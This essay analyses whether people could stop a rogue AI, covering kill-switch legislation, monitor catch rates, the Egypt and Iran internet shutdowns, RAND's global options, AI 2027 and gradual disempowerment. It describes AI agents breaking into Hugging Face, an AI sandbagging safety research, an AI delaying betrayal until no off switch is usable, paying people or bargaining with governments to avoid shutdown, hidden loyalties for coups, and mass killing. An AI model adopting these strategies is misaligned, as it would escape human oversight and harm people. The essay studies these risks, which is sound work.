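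Losing its technicians would affect a data centre more slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faulty chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Even on the pessimistic assumption that every fault ruined a chip, the site would have lost about 9 per cent of its chips a year. After five years without repairs, it would still have more than 60 per cent of them. In practice, a broken pump or power supply could stop many chips at once, and the power stations would probably fail long before the chips if their own crews stayed at home.

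The objection is right about any single building, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". People would need to know which buildings to switch off, and their owners would have to agree to it or obey an order.

### Stopping one company's model

The simplest case is an AI that runs only on its maker's computers. OpenAI took more than a week to notice the July attack, and has since changed its procedures. A monitoring system now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI told Axios that this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI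 made the claim already knowing what the attack looked like.

An off switch is of little use against an AI if nobody notices it misbehaving. Anthropic has published results from testing its own monitors on 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. The monitors caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 in all ten.

In the United States, two members of Congress have proposed letting the government order a shutdown. Their July 2026 bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow or stop them (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use it after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists triggers including a loss of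 control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

A law like this could work well against a model that is still on its developer's machines, but it would do much less about copies running on stolen or foreign computers. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested a way to reach those copies. Advanced chips would stop working unless somebody kept renewing their licence, so an AI couldn't run on a stolen chip indefinitely. The think tank says that today's versions of the technology would need to be made harder to get round, and that countries would have to coordinate to put it into every advanced chip.

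If none of this worked, people might try to cut the connections between computers. Governments have done that to whole countries.

### Egypt, 2011

On 27 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian government ordered the four leading internet providers to cut off access. Radsch (2011) reports that they complied shortly after midnight. The state could enforce the order because it owned the lines that brought the internet into the country. One smaller provider, Noor, stayed online through 30 January, and Radsch finds it plausible that its large foreign clients, such as Coca-Cola and ExxonMobil, were the reason.

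*Egypt Takes $90 Million Hit From Internet Blackout* (Schwartz, 2011) reports that the order also covered mobile networks and text messages. Landlines kept working, and some Egyptians used old dial-up modems to reach providers abroad. Service returned on 2 February, after about five days. It is not certain why the government gave in, but the blackout had failed to stop the protests, and Mubarak resigned nine days later.

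The OECD estimated that Egypt's 2011 internet and phone shutdown cost $90 million, or $18 million a day. Associated Press' *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011) explains that the blocked services made up roughly 3 to 4 per cent of Egypt's output. The country produced around $600 million a day, and 3 per cent of that is $18 million. The estimate therefore covers little more than the lost sales of phone and internet companies. The OECD called it a minimum, and CIPESA's *OECD Estimates Economic Impact of Shutting Down Internet And Mobile Phone Services* notes that it leaves out losses in e-commerce, tourism and call centres.

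### Iran, 2026

Iran's government went much further during the protests of January 2026. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) reports that the Supreme National Security Council sent the shutdown order to the state company that runs the country's international connections. Belson's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (2026) tracks the result in Cloudflare's traffic data. On the afternoon of 8 January, Iranian networks stopped publishing the routes that the rest of the internet needs to reach most of their newer addresses. Between 8 and 8:30 that evening, traffic fell by nearly 90 per cent, and by about 10:15 it was effectively zero.

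The government needed people to carry out the shutdown, and at least one of them objected. The head of the mobile operator Irancell lost his job. Press reports suggested that he had resisted the shutdown, while industry insiders told Filterwatch that he had disagreed only about the technical method. His replacement had close ties to the defence ministry.

It is less clear what kept working. Filterwatch reports that the authorities even cut mobile phones, landlines and the domestic network of Iranian websites. But it also describes volunteers using domestic infrastructure that had stayed on, so the domestic network was probably not cut completely. State-aligned news outlets kept posting to Telegram and X throughout. Thousands of other people connected through smuggled or privately owned Starlink satellite terminals.

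The authorities restored services selectively. Text messages returned first, around 15 January, followed by banking and ride-hailing apps on the domestic network. Google Search came back on about 18 January, while most foreign sites remained blocked. Wider access followed on 27 January, but in mid-February traffic was still only 59 per cent of its earlier level.

Beyond disrupting services, the government could decide which ones worked and for whom. Esfandiari and Payande argue in *The Sovereignty Paradox* that the episode showed how easily a state can use people's reliance on the network to exert authority over them. An AI that controlled the same gateway could do the same, for as long as the people with physical access to the equipment let it.

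Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, put the loss from the shutdown at about $34.5 million a day. He said the average online business could survive about 20 days and that the country was nearing that point, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's internet traffic recovers 18 days after nationwide shutdown* (2026). Filterwatch thinks these losses, along with unrest at home and diplomatic pressure, helped persuade the authorities to reopen parts of the network. *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* had argued that economic and political damage would limit how long the government could keep the country offline.

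The limit was much higher than 20 days. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the government imposed a second blackout that lasted 88 days. Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) reports that the domestic network stayed available this time, though with poor service, and that senior officials had special SIM cards for the global internet. According to DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026), the National Security Council also approved Internet Pro, a paid service for selected groups such as technology companies and vetted merchants. President Masoud Pezeshkian ordered the reopening in late May, when negotiators seemed close to a more permanent truce.

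An official at Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated that the internet shutdown caused direct losses of $30 million to $40 million a day, and total losses of nearly $80 million a day, according to Shafaq News' *Iran restores internet access after months of restrictions*. Over 88 days, the total would come to about $7 billion. Officials estimated that the blackout and the war together had put nearly two million people out of work, according to the Jerusalem Post. Iran's labour ministry denied that the shutdown had caused any job losses.

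A government that thinks its survival is at stake may therefore keep a country offline for months. But the officials who made that choice still had internet access, and might have chosen differently without it. Such exemptions would also weaken a shutdown aimed at an AI, which could try to escape through any connection left open.

### Switching off the world

Both governments controlled the few routes by which traffic entered their country, but nobody controls such routes for the whole world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) asks whether the United States, acting alone and at short notice, could stop an AI that had spread worldwide.

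He considers three ways to shut down the internet:

- **Withdrawing routes.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest international carriers all stopped doing this, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the American government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Disabling the directory.** The domain name system translates names like example.com into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of it, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. Because other computers keep copies of the directory, lookups would fail only gradually, mostly after a day. A capable AI could simply use the numbers.
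- **Disconnecting cables.** More than a thousand exchange points and 600 undersea cables, some of them still planned, connect the world's networks. Disabling 10 to 20 of the largest exchanges and some key cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Stopping all of it would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and private and satellite links would remain.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it from every infected computer, and organise this without the internet.

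Vermeer also examines a more drastic option, exploding nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and nobody can know how well it would work without trying it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer says a pulse would make sense only if it reduced the AI's ability to threaten people more than it reduced people's ability to fight back, which is a sensible test for an internet shutdown too.

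His last option is to release other AI programs to compete with the rogue one for computing power or to hunt it down. He considers this more promising than the others but highly speculative, since a program strong enough to win might also be hard to control.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not offer an effective solution, which makes preventing such a crisis more important. This gloomy answer to the Live Science objection depends on the large assumption that the AI can survive and function without human maintainers, while Live Science is writing about an AI that can't. Vermeer also leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, though he says they would probably be better where authorities can identify the targets. Authorities could do that if the AI still needed large data centres. His paper shows how hard it would be to stop an AI that no longer depends on people,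 which is a good reason to act before then.

He also looks mainly for actions that one country could take alone. If governments had agreed on a plan beforehand, each could cut its own connections, as Egypt and Iran did. But the AI could still run on computers in any country that refused.

### When a shutdown is worth its price

Suppose officials suspect that an AI is about to do serious harm. Let *p* be the chance that they are right, *H* the harm it would do, and *e* the share of that harm a shutdown would prevent. If the shutdown costs *c* a day and lasts *d* days, it is worth ordering when

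p × e × H > c × d.

At Iran's rate of $80 million a day, a week-long shutdown would cost $560 million. If officials think there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack and that going offline would prevent half the damage, they should order the shutdown only if the attack would do more than about $11 billion of damage ($560 million ÷ 0.05), slightly more than NotPetya did worldwide.

Iran produces about $1 billion a day, so the blackout cost it around 8 per cent of its output. If a worldwide blackout cost the same share of the world's output, which is about $320 billion a day, the loss would be roughly $25 billion a day.

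| One week offline | Cost | Harm that justifies it at p = 10%, e = 50% | Harm that justifies it if both are 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | $560 million | $11 billion | $560 million |
| The world | $175 billion | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion |

Under the cautious assumptions, even an attack that did the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage Amodei fears would not justify a week without the internet. A shutdown would probably cost more than the table shows, because Iran's domestic network kept running and richer countries do more of their business online. It could also cause deaths, since hospitals and emergency services use the same networks.

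Growing digital dependence raises *c*, and with it the harm people would tolerate before switching off the network. If the cost of a day offline doubles, so does every figure in the last two columns. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect economic and strategic pressure to place AI in more critical systems with wider permissions. They think this will probably lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which a malfunction or a hostile AI could cause a loss of control. This wider use would also make a shutdown more expensive, and an AI could raise the cost further by being useful, without threatening anyone.

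Uncertainty about *p* helps the AI too. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which a simulated National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the council's main needs was to know who was responsible. In a real attack, officials might waste days suspecting a foreign government while the AI spread.

The formula works less well for the worst cases. If people were confident that an AI was about to kill everyone, and that a shutdown would stop it, they would accept almost any disruption. The disruption from a shutdown protects an AI best when its intentions are unclear, or when it takes power so gradually that no single week's harm seems to justify switching it off. Even then, instead of shutting down the internet, people may be able to switch off only the data centres that run the AI, which would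 leave most phones, shops and power stations connected. I think this is the strongest part of the off-switch objection, though it will get weaker as more hospitals, companies and governments come to rely on AI for their daily work.

### Paying, sabotage and robots

An AI that needs people can pay them instead of fighting them. Data centres already buy electricity and hire technicians, and the staff would have no reason to stop work if they kept getting paid. An AI could also bargain openly with a government, perhaps by offering medicines or military advice in return for electricity and protection. It would need only one willing country with enough electricity. The rest of the world would then have to accept this or attack a country that might have nuclear weapons.

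A bargain with a host government limits the AI, because the host could stop supplying it. The host would have power over the AI, so the AI would not be effectively godlike in that country. But people in other countries might have no such power, and they could face an AI and a government that protected each other.

Live Science's point about self-defeating attacks is a good reason for an AI not to wreck the whole network, but a much weaker reason not to take control of it, since control would keep the AI's supplies coming. An AI might also black out a region where it had no data centres. Fear for its own survival restrains only an AI that cares about surviving and understands what it needs, and the July agents misjudged something as simple as how their test worked. Live Science's main worry is limited systems that have access to critical infrastructure and cause harm because they don't know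 any better.

Robots could remove the need for people altogether, but they would have to do far more than replace broken servers. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, each with more than 100,000 parts from a worldwide network of suppliers. To do without people, an AI would need robots to run that supply chain and the mines and power stations that supply it, and to build more robots. If robots replaced most of those workers, the AI would still depend on the rest, who could go on strike.

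An AI wouldn't need all of this immediately, because chips last for years. On the earlier estimate, a group of agents as large as the one that attacked Hugging Face could run on about 200 chips. Those would need around 300 kilowatts, which a few hectares of solar panels with batteries could supply in a sunny place. The AI could conceivably survive that way for years with very little help. But it would have far less computing power than its opponents, and any factory it built would need much more electricity, as well as materials from people who might refuse to sell them.

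## Power that people hand over: AI 2027, gradual disempowerment and rule by a benevolent machine

People could keep a hidden AI small by refusing to sell it chips and materials, but they might not want to refuse. If an AI ran companies, ministries or armies better than people do, their owners and leaders could put it in charge, so it wouldn't have to steal any passwords. It could keep that power without a fight for as long as nobody tried to take it back.

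### From adviser to ruler

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed story of this kind. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and the group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AIs, from Agent-1 to Agent-5, with a Chinese rival a few months behind. The story has two endings, one in which people slow down and stay in control and another in which they keep racing and hand over power a piece at a time.

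| Date in the story | What people hand over | Why they do it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | A say in OpenBrain's strategy | Agent-3 has built up a good record on short-term decisions |
| September 2027 | OpenBrain's cybersecurity and much of its daily running | Agent-4 is a superhuman hacker, and the company fears Chinese spies |
| November 2027 | More freedom in product design, lobbying and weapons research | Nothing has visibly gone wrong, and Agent-5 offers a decisive lead over China |
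| December 2027 | Advice to generals, cabinet members and leaders in Congress | Agent-5 is better than any human adviser |
| 2028 | Factories in special economic zones, and a large role in the armed forces | Agent-5 warns that China is building terrifying new weapons |
| 2029 | Both countries' AI chips, to a jointly designed successor | The successor is supposed to end the arms race |
| 2030 | Land where people live | There are trillions of dollars at stake, and the AI has captured governments and the media |

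In mid-2030 the successor, Consensus-1, finds people too much of an obstacle and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

People get a clear warning in autumn 2027. OpenBrain's researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as though it had been putting some of its ability into sabotaging the work. Other tests suggest that it often thinks about deception. A committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to keep using it, because the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese company is only two months behind.

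AI 2027 deliberately avoids giving its AI, Agent-5, irresistible powers of persuasion, and says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 gains influence mainly by giving excellent advice, until officials can't bear the thought of working without it. In December 2027 it could plausibly launch a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it waits. The scenario is a good reply to anyone who relies on an off switch, because a patient AI can delay its betrayal until nobody is willing or able to use one.

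The story depends heavily on the race with China. Fear of China explains why OpenBrain gives Agent-4 the cybersecurity job, why the committee keeps it running and why the generals accept weapons with no human in the loop. Without a close rival, two committee members might well have voted differently.

The ending also needs a lot of robots. By the end of 2028 the special zones make a million a month, and AI 2027 estimates that a self-sufficient robot economy would double in about a year. At that pace the zones would build roughly 32 million more robots by mid-2030. If each worked around the clock, it would put in about four times the hours of a person with a 40-hour week, so together they would match about 130 million workers. The world has around 3.5 billion workers. AI 2027 expects trade with people to speed up the growth, and a doubling time of six months would raise the total to the equivalent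 of about 250 million workers.

Consensus-1 wouldn't have to replace every worker, since it would have no use for schools or restaurants. But it would kill the people who run most of the world's mines, ports and power stations with a fairly small workforce ready to replace them. The ending therefore requires faster growth than these figures show, or robots that do much more work per hour than people.

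In early 2026 AI Futures Project checked its predictions for 2025. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved its forecast for the leap from automated coding to superintelligence from 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

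They also found that the top American companies were at most about two months apart, rather than three to nine months. A closer race makes it harder for one company's AI to outclass all the others, but leaves each company less time to stop and investigate a warning. The grades are weak evidence about the political half of the story, because nobody in the 2025 chapters puts an AI in charge of a government or an army.

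### Losing power without an enemy

In *AI 2027*, an AI plots against people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors argue that people could lose control of society even if no AI plotted against them.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the reasons why states and companies pay attention to people. Some are formal, such as elections and consumer choice. But a government also can't function without taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, or a company without workers and customers. A ruler who treats people badly enough will face strikes, emigration or mutiny.

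AI could weaken this dependence one job at a time. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't, and a country that automates its army may frighten a country that hasn't. Each decision makes sense to the person who makes it, but together they produce a society whose institutions no longer need most of its members. Those members then have little leverage. They may still have the vote, but they would depend on the institutions' goodwill.

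The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying, and governments that depend on those companies for revenue have a reason to write laws that favor them. People might no longer be able to reverse the process by the time they wanted to.

Soldiers are the clearest example of why people's cooperation matters. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha Group refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A drone squadron that followed its software would have carried out the attack. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could reduce the amount of human support needed to seize or consolidate power.

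Taxes work in a similar way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government collects $100 billion a year: $50 billion from wages, $30 billion from what people spend and $20 billion from company profits. AI then starts doing half of all paid work, so the tax on wages falls to $25 billion. People cut their spending by a quarter, so the tax on spending falls to $22.5 billion. To keep its budget, the government must now collect $52.5 billion from companies. The share of its money that comes from ordinary people has fallen from four-fifths to less than half.

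States that live on oil money, an example Kulveit and his co-authors use, offer a partial test. A government that can sell oil has less need to bargain with taxpayers, and many oil states are autocracies. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and found no general tendency for growing oil wealth to make them less democratic. This suggests that good institutions can outlive the conditions that produced them. Oil states still need human police and soldiers, though, so they are only a mild version of what the paper describes.

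Pensioners may be a better counterexample. They do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies are afraid to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. Supporters of the paper could reply that younger people still count the votes and enforce the results, and that most of them have parents and expect to grow old. The disagreement is over whether voting gives people power by itself or only with the support of those whose work the state needs. No country has yet held an election in which almost nobody's work was needed, so there is no direct evidence either way.

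### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect something much less dramatic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they distinguish what a system can do (*capability*) from its ability to change the world around it (*power*). A brilliant new employee with no budget or keys is very capable but has hardly any power. Narayanan and Kapoor think people should worry less about how clever AI becomes and more about what they allow it to control.

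They also expect adoption to take decades, and their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned whole factories around small motors and retrained their workers. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, includes a similar scenario in which customisation, security reviews and staff training slow adoption by companies.

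Narayanan and Kapoor don't think competition will force companies to give up control, because poorly controlled machines are bad for business. In October 2023, for example, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding.

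That example works because the damage was obvious and the victim's injuries led quickly to a penalty. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes harm that no company would be penalized for, since the clerks' loss of influence doesn't hurt the company that replaces them with AI. Slow adoption doesn't refute the paper either, because people could still lose power if it took fifty years instead of five, though they would have more time to notice and respond while they still had some leverage.

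Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has been more persuasive than debaters and canvassers in experiments, which makes this prediction look doubtful, but the researchers never asked participants for more than a small sacrifice.

### How much people have handed over so far

Figures for the wider economy mostly support the slow view. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, 3.7 per cent of companies said in September 2023 that they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 per cent said so two years later. The bureau then broadened the question to cover AI use in any part of the business, and about 18 per cent of companies reported using it at the end of 2025.

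These numbers aren't enough to predict when most companies will use AI. The share on the original question would reach half around 2038 if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, but around the start of 2029 if it kept growing by the same percentage each year.

Using AI is also far from handing it power. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that Americans used generative AI during 5.7 per cent of their working hours in August 2025. Spending on AI was small too. According to AI Futures Project, OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, slightly more than *AI 2027* had predicted. The world economy produces that much in about an hour and a half.

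Adoption has been much faster at the companies that make AI. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that programming is unusually easy to hand over, since a programmer can test code in minutes and, unlike a surgeon, undo a mistake. Kulveit and his co-authors could point out that a company that often warns about losing control of AI handed most of its coding to AI in sixteen months.

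The evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor on how fast most of the economy is changing, but it doesn't show where the change will lead. Employers in rich countries still pay workers roughly half of national income or more, which they wouldn't do if they could manage without them. A long fall in that share would be a more worrying sign of disempowerment than a rise in the number of chatbot users.

### Albania's AI minister

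Albania has already given an AI a high office, at least in name. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented the AI, Diella, as a member of his new cabinet. He said it would take over decisions on public tenders step by step and make them completely free of corruption.

Diella was a modest system that had started that January as the assistant on the website where Albanians apply for official documents. It had helped issue about 36,600 of them. The government's information agency built it with help from Microsoft. Its avatar in the cabinet was a woman in traditional dress, and its speech to parliament was a video that played while opposition members banged on their desks.

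Diella had even less legal authority. Albania's constitution is written for human ministers, and the president's decree made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Any power that came with the office therefore belonged to him. The government explained little about who would check Diella's decisions, and by the end of 2025 it had not publicly shown that the system had decided any tenders. Rama could have switched Diella off at any time, and it couldn't run without the agency's engineers.

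Diella shows why voters might want governments to hand power to machines, though it is weak evidence that governments are doing so. Many Albanians distrust the officials who award contracts, and software has no relatives to favor. But the people who maintain the software might favor theirs. In December 2025 a court put the information agency's director and her deputy under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Anyone who can change such a system's instructions can decide who wins the contracts and then blame the machine.

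### When the owners hold the power

This problem would be far more serious with a superintelligence. If it obeyed its owners, they would have the power that the machine has in Bostrom's scenario, and everyone else might be no better able to resist them than to resist the machine. Chan and colleagues point out that the checks between companies, states and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute the others.

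In *AI 2027*, the White House worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful and considers replacing its chief executive, but backs off after intense protests from the staff. Those protests can work only while OpenBrain needs its staff. Most of them no longer contribute anything useful to the research by then, so a chief executive with an obedient AI might soon be able to ignore them. Even in the ending where people keep control, a small committee directs the most powerful AI.

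In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, published Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which assumes that the heads of AI companies would be well placed to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published that April, describes one way to do it. Someone at an AI company secretly trains a model to be loyal to one person. The model passes its loyalty on to the models it helps to build, and the government later installs them in its army. If nobody finds the hidden loyalty in time, a few people with access to the training could carry out a coup that would ordinarily need thousands of soldiers to take part or stand aside.

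Kokotajlo's group now wants to prevent this kind of concentration. In a July 2026 essay described in Axios' *First look*, he and five co-authors propose delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries. According to Axios, they argue that a slower pace would reduce several dangers, including the concentration of AI power in a few countries and companies. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work.

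Spreading superintelligence among several owners would make it harder for any one of them to rule alone. Openness would make secret loyalties easier to find, since more people would be looking for them. But neither measure addresses the problem described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because ten competing companies could stop needing workers just as easily as one. Having more owners could also increase racing, which is why the proposal includes a verified slowdown by the United States and China.

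An AI's owner would face limits that an independent AI would not. A government can arrest the owner or seize the data centres as long as its police and army still obey it. The owner can also lose control of the AI. To become effectively godlike, an owner would have to both keep the AI obedient and escape the government's control, and an AI capable of defeating the government might be hard to keep obedient.

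Ordinary users could face a smaller version of the same imbalance. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz worries that somebody could use personal AI advisers to manipulate people who have much less power. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that his design for such advisers should rule out interference by third parties, if companies honoured it. But if nobody could make a company honour it, users would depend on that company's good behaviour, even if it never manipulated them.

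### Would a kind machine still be a master?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that once computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. If people were lucky, the computers might keep them as pets. Many researchers have concluded that the task is to make the computers friendly. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that friendliness would not be enough.

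Sparrow relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's version of the republican idea of domination. For Pettit, the power to interfere with people dominates them only if it is arbitrary, meaning that nothing forces whoever holds it to follow those people's interests as they see them. For example, a tax that voters can challenge and repeal interferes with them without dominating them.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, breaks Sparrow's argument into premises. Slightly simplified, they are:

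1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow spends most of the paper defending the third premise against objections. One is that a friendly AI might interfere only for people's own good, but a benevolent dictator does the same. Another is that it might ask people what they want and then carry out their wishes. Sparrow replies that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", so that people can stop a ruler whose reasons don't convince them. Citizens can overthrow their government as a last resort, but they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence that was able to defeat every attempt to limit it.

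Sparrow argues that even if the AI's makers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone, it would still be able to. People would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests, and he doubts that anybody could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Locking in its motives would also be risky, because its fixed idea of what people want might be wrong.

He also applies Pettit's test of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Free citizens can do this even when one is much richer than the other. People who lived alongside a superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep it happy, much as a dog tries to please whoever feeds it.

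The third premise holds only for a machine that people can't resist or correct. If people kept a reliable way to overrule it or switch it off, they could contest its decisions, and it would not be their master in Pettit's sense. Sparrow's argument therefore applies only to an effectively godlike AI, and a system could be far cleverer than any human without being one.

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, and he tests the argument by putting God in the machine's place. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Every point Sparrow makes about the AI also applies to this God. God's kindness would not prevent domination, nobody could overthrow God, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's premises should therefore hope that God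 doesn't exist. A person who would be glad if God existed has to reject one of those premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the first.

He supports this with two imagined futures. In both, a friendly AI helps people become rich and decadent, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their comfort. In the first future the AI can't act against their wishes, so they destroy or enslave all other intelligent life. In the second it can, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second AI is plainly better, even though it dominates people. He concludes that people should want to be *optimally* free, or as free as possible while a good ruler can still stop them for the right reasons. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents must have some unchecked power over their children because removing it would deprive the children of intimacy and proper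 care.

Sparrow and Luck agree that a kind superintelligence would be a master, but disagree about whether people should always refuse one. Luck compares the decision to boarding a plane to show why this matters. People accept a small risk of a crash because they will probably arrive safely. Nobody would board if the best possible result were a hijacking that everyone survived. If even a friendly superintelligence would be a bad outcome, people could reject the project without working out the odds, unless the alternatives were worse.

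Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, reject the comparison with God. They call Luck's approach highly problematic if people understand how a superintelligent AI works, and even more problematic if they don't. Their objection is easier to defend if people don't understand the AI. Swinburne's God is good by definition, but the makers of an AI have to judge its character from its behaviour, and it might behave well only because they are watching. If people did understand the AI, they might be able to build limits into it, and would then have less reason to accept it as a master.

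Luck's comparison with parents and children has a similar weakness. Children grow up, and until they do, a court can take them away from cruel parents. People ruled by an effectively godlike AI would never outgrow its control, and no court could protect them from it. His story about the aliens shows only that domination can be better than mass murder. It doesn't show that people should build an AI to dominate them before they know whether they will ever need one.

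Sparrow's side has a difficulty too. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that a person's fellow citizens could always overpower her if enough of them acted together, so on Pettit's definition they already dominate her. If he is right, nobody can be completely free of domination, and the second premise requires something impossible. A republican can answer that domination comes in degrees. A single AI could overpower someone as soon as it decided to, whereas millions of citizens would first have to agree, and some of them would probably object.

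Luck says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler, and people living under one might find it very hard to tell. In the 2029 of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 has so far behaved just as a kind ruler would. Most diseases can be cured, poverty has ended, and people trust it more with every week that it doesn't betray them.
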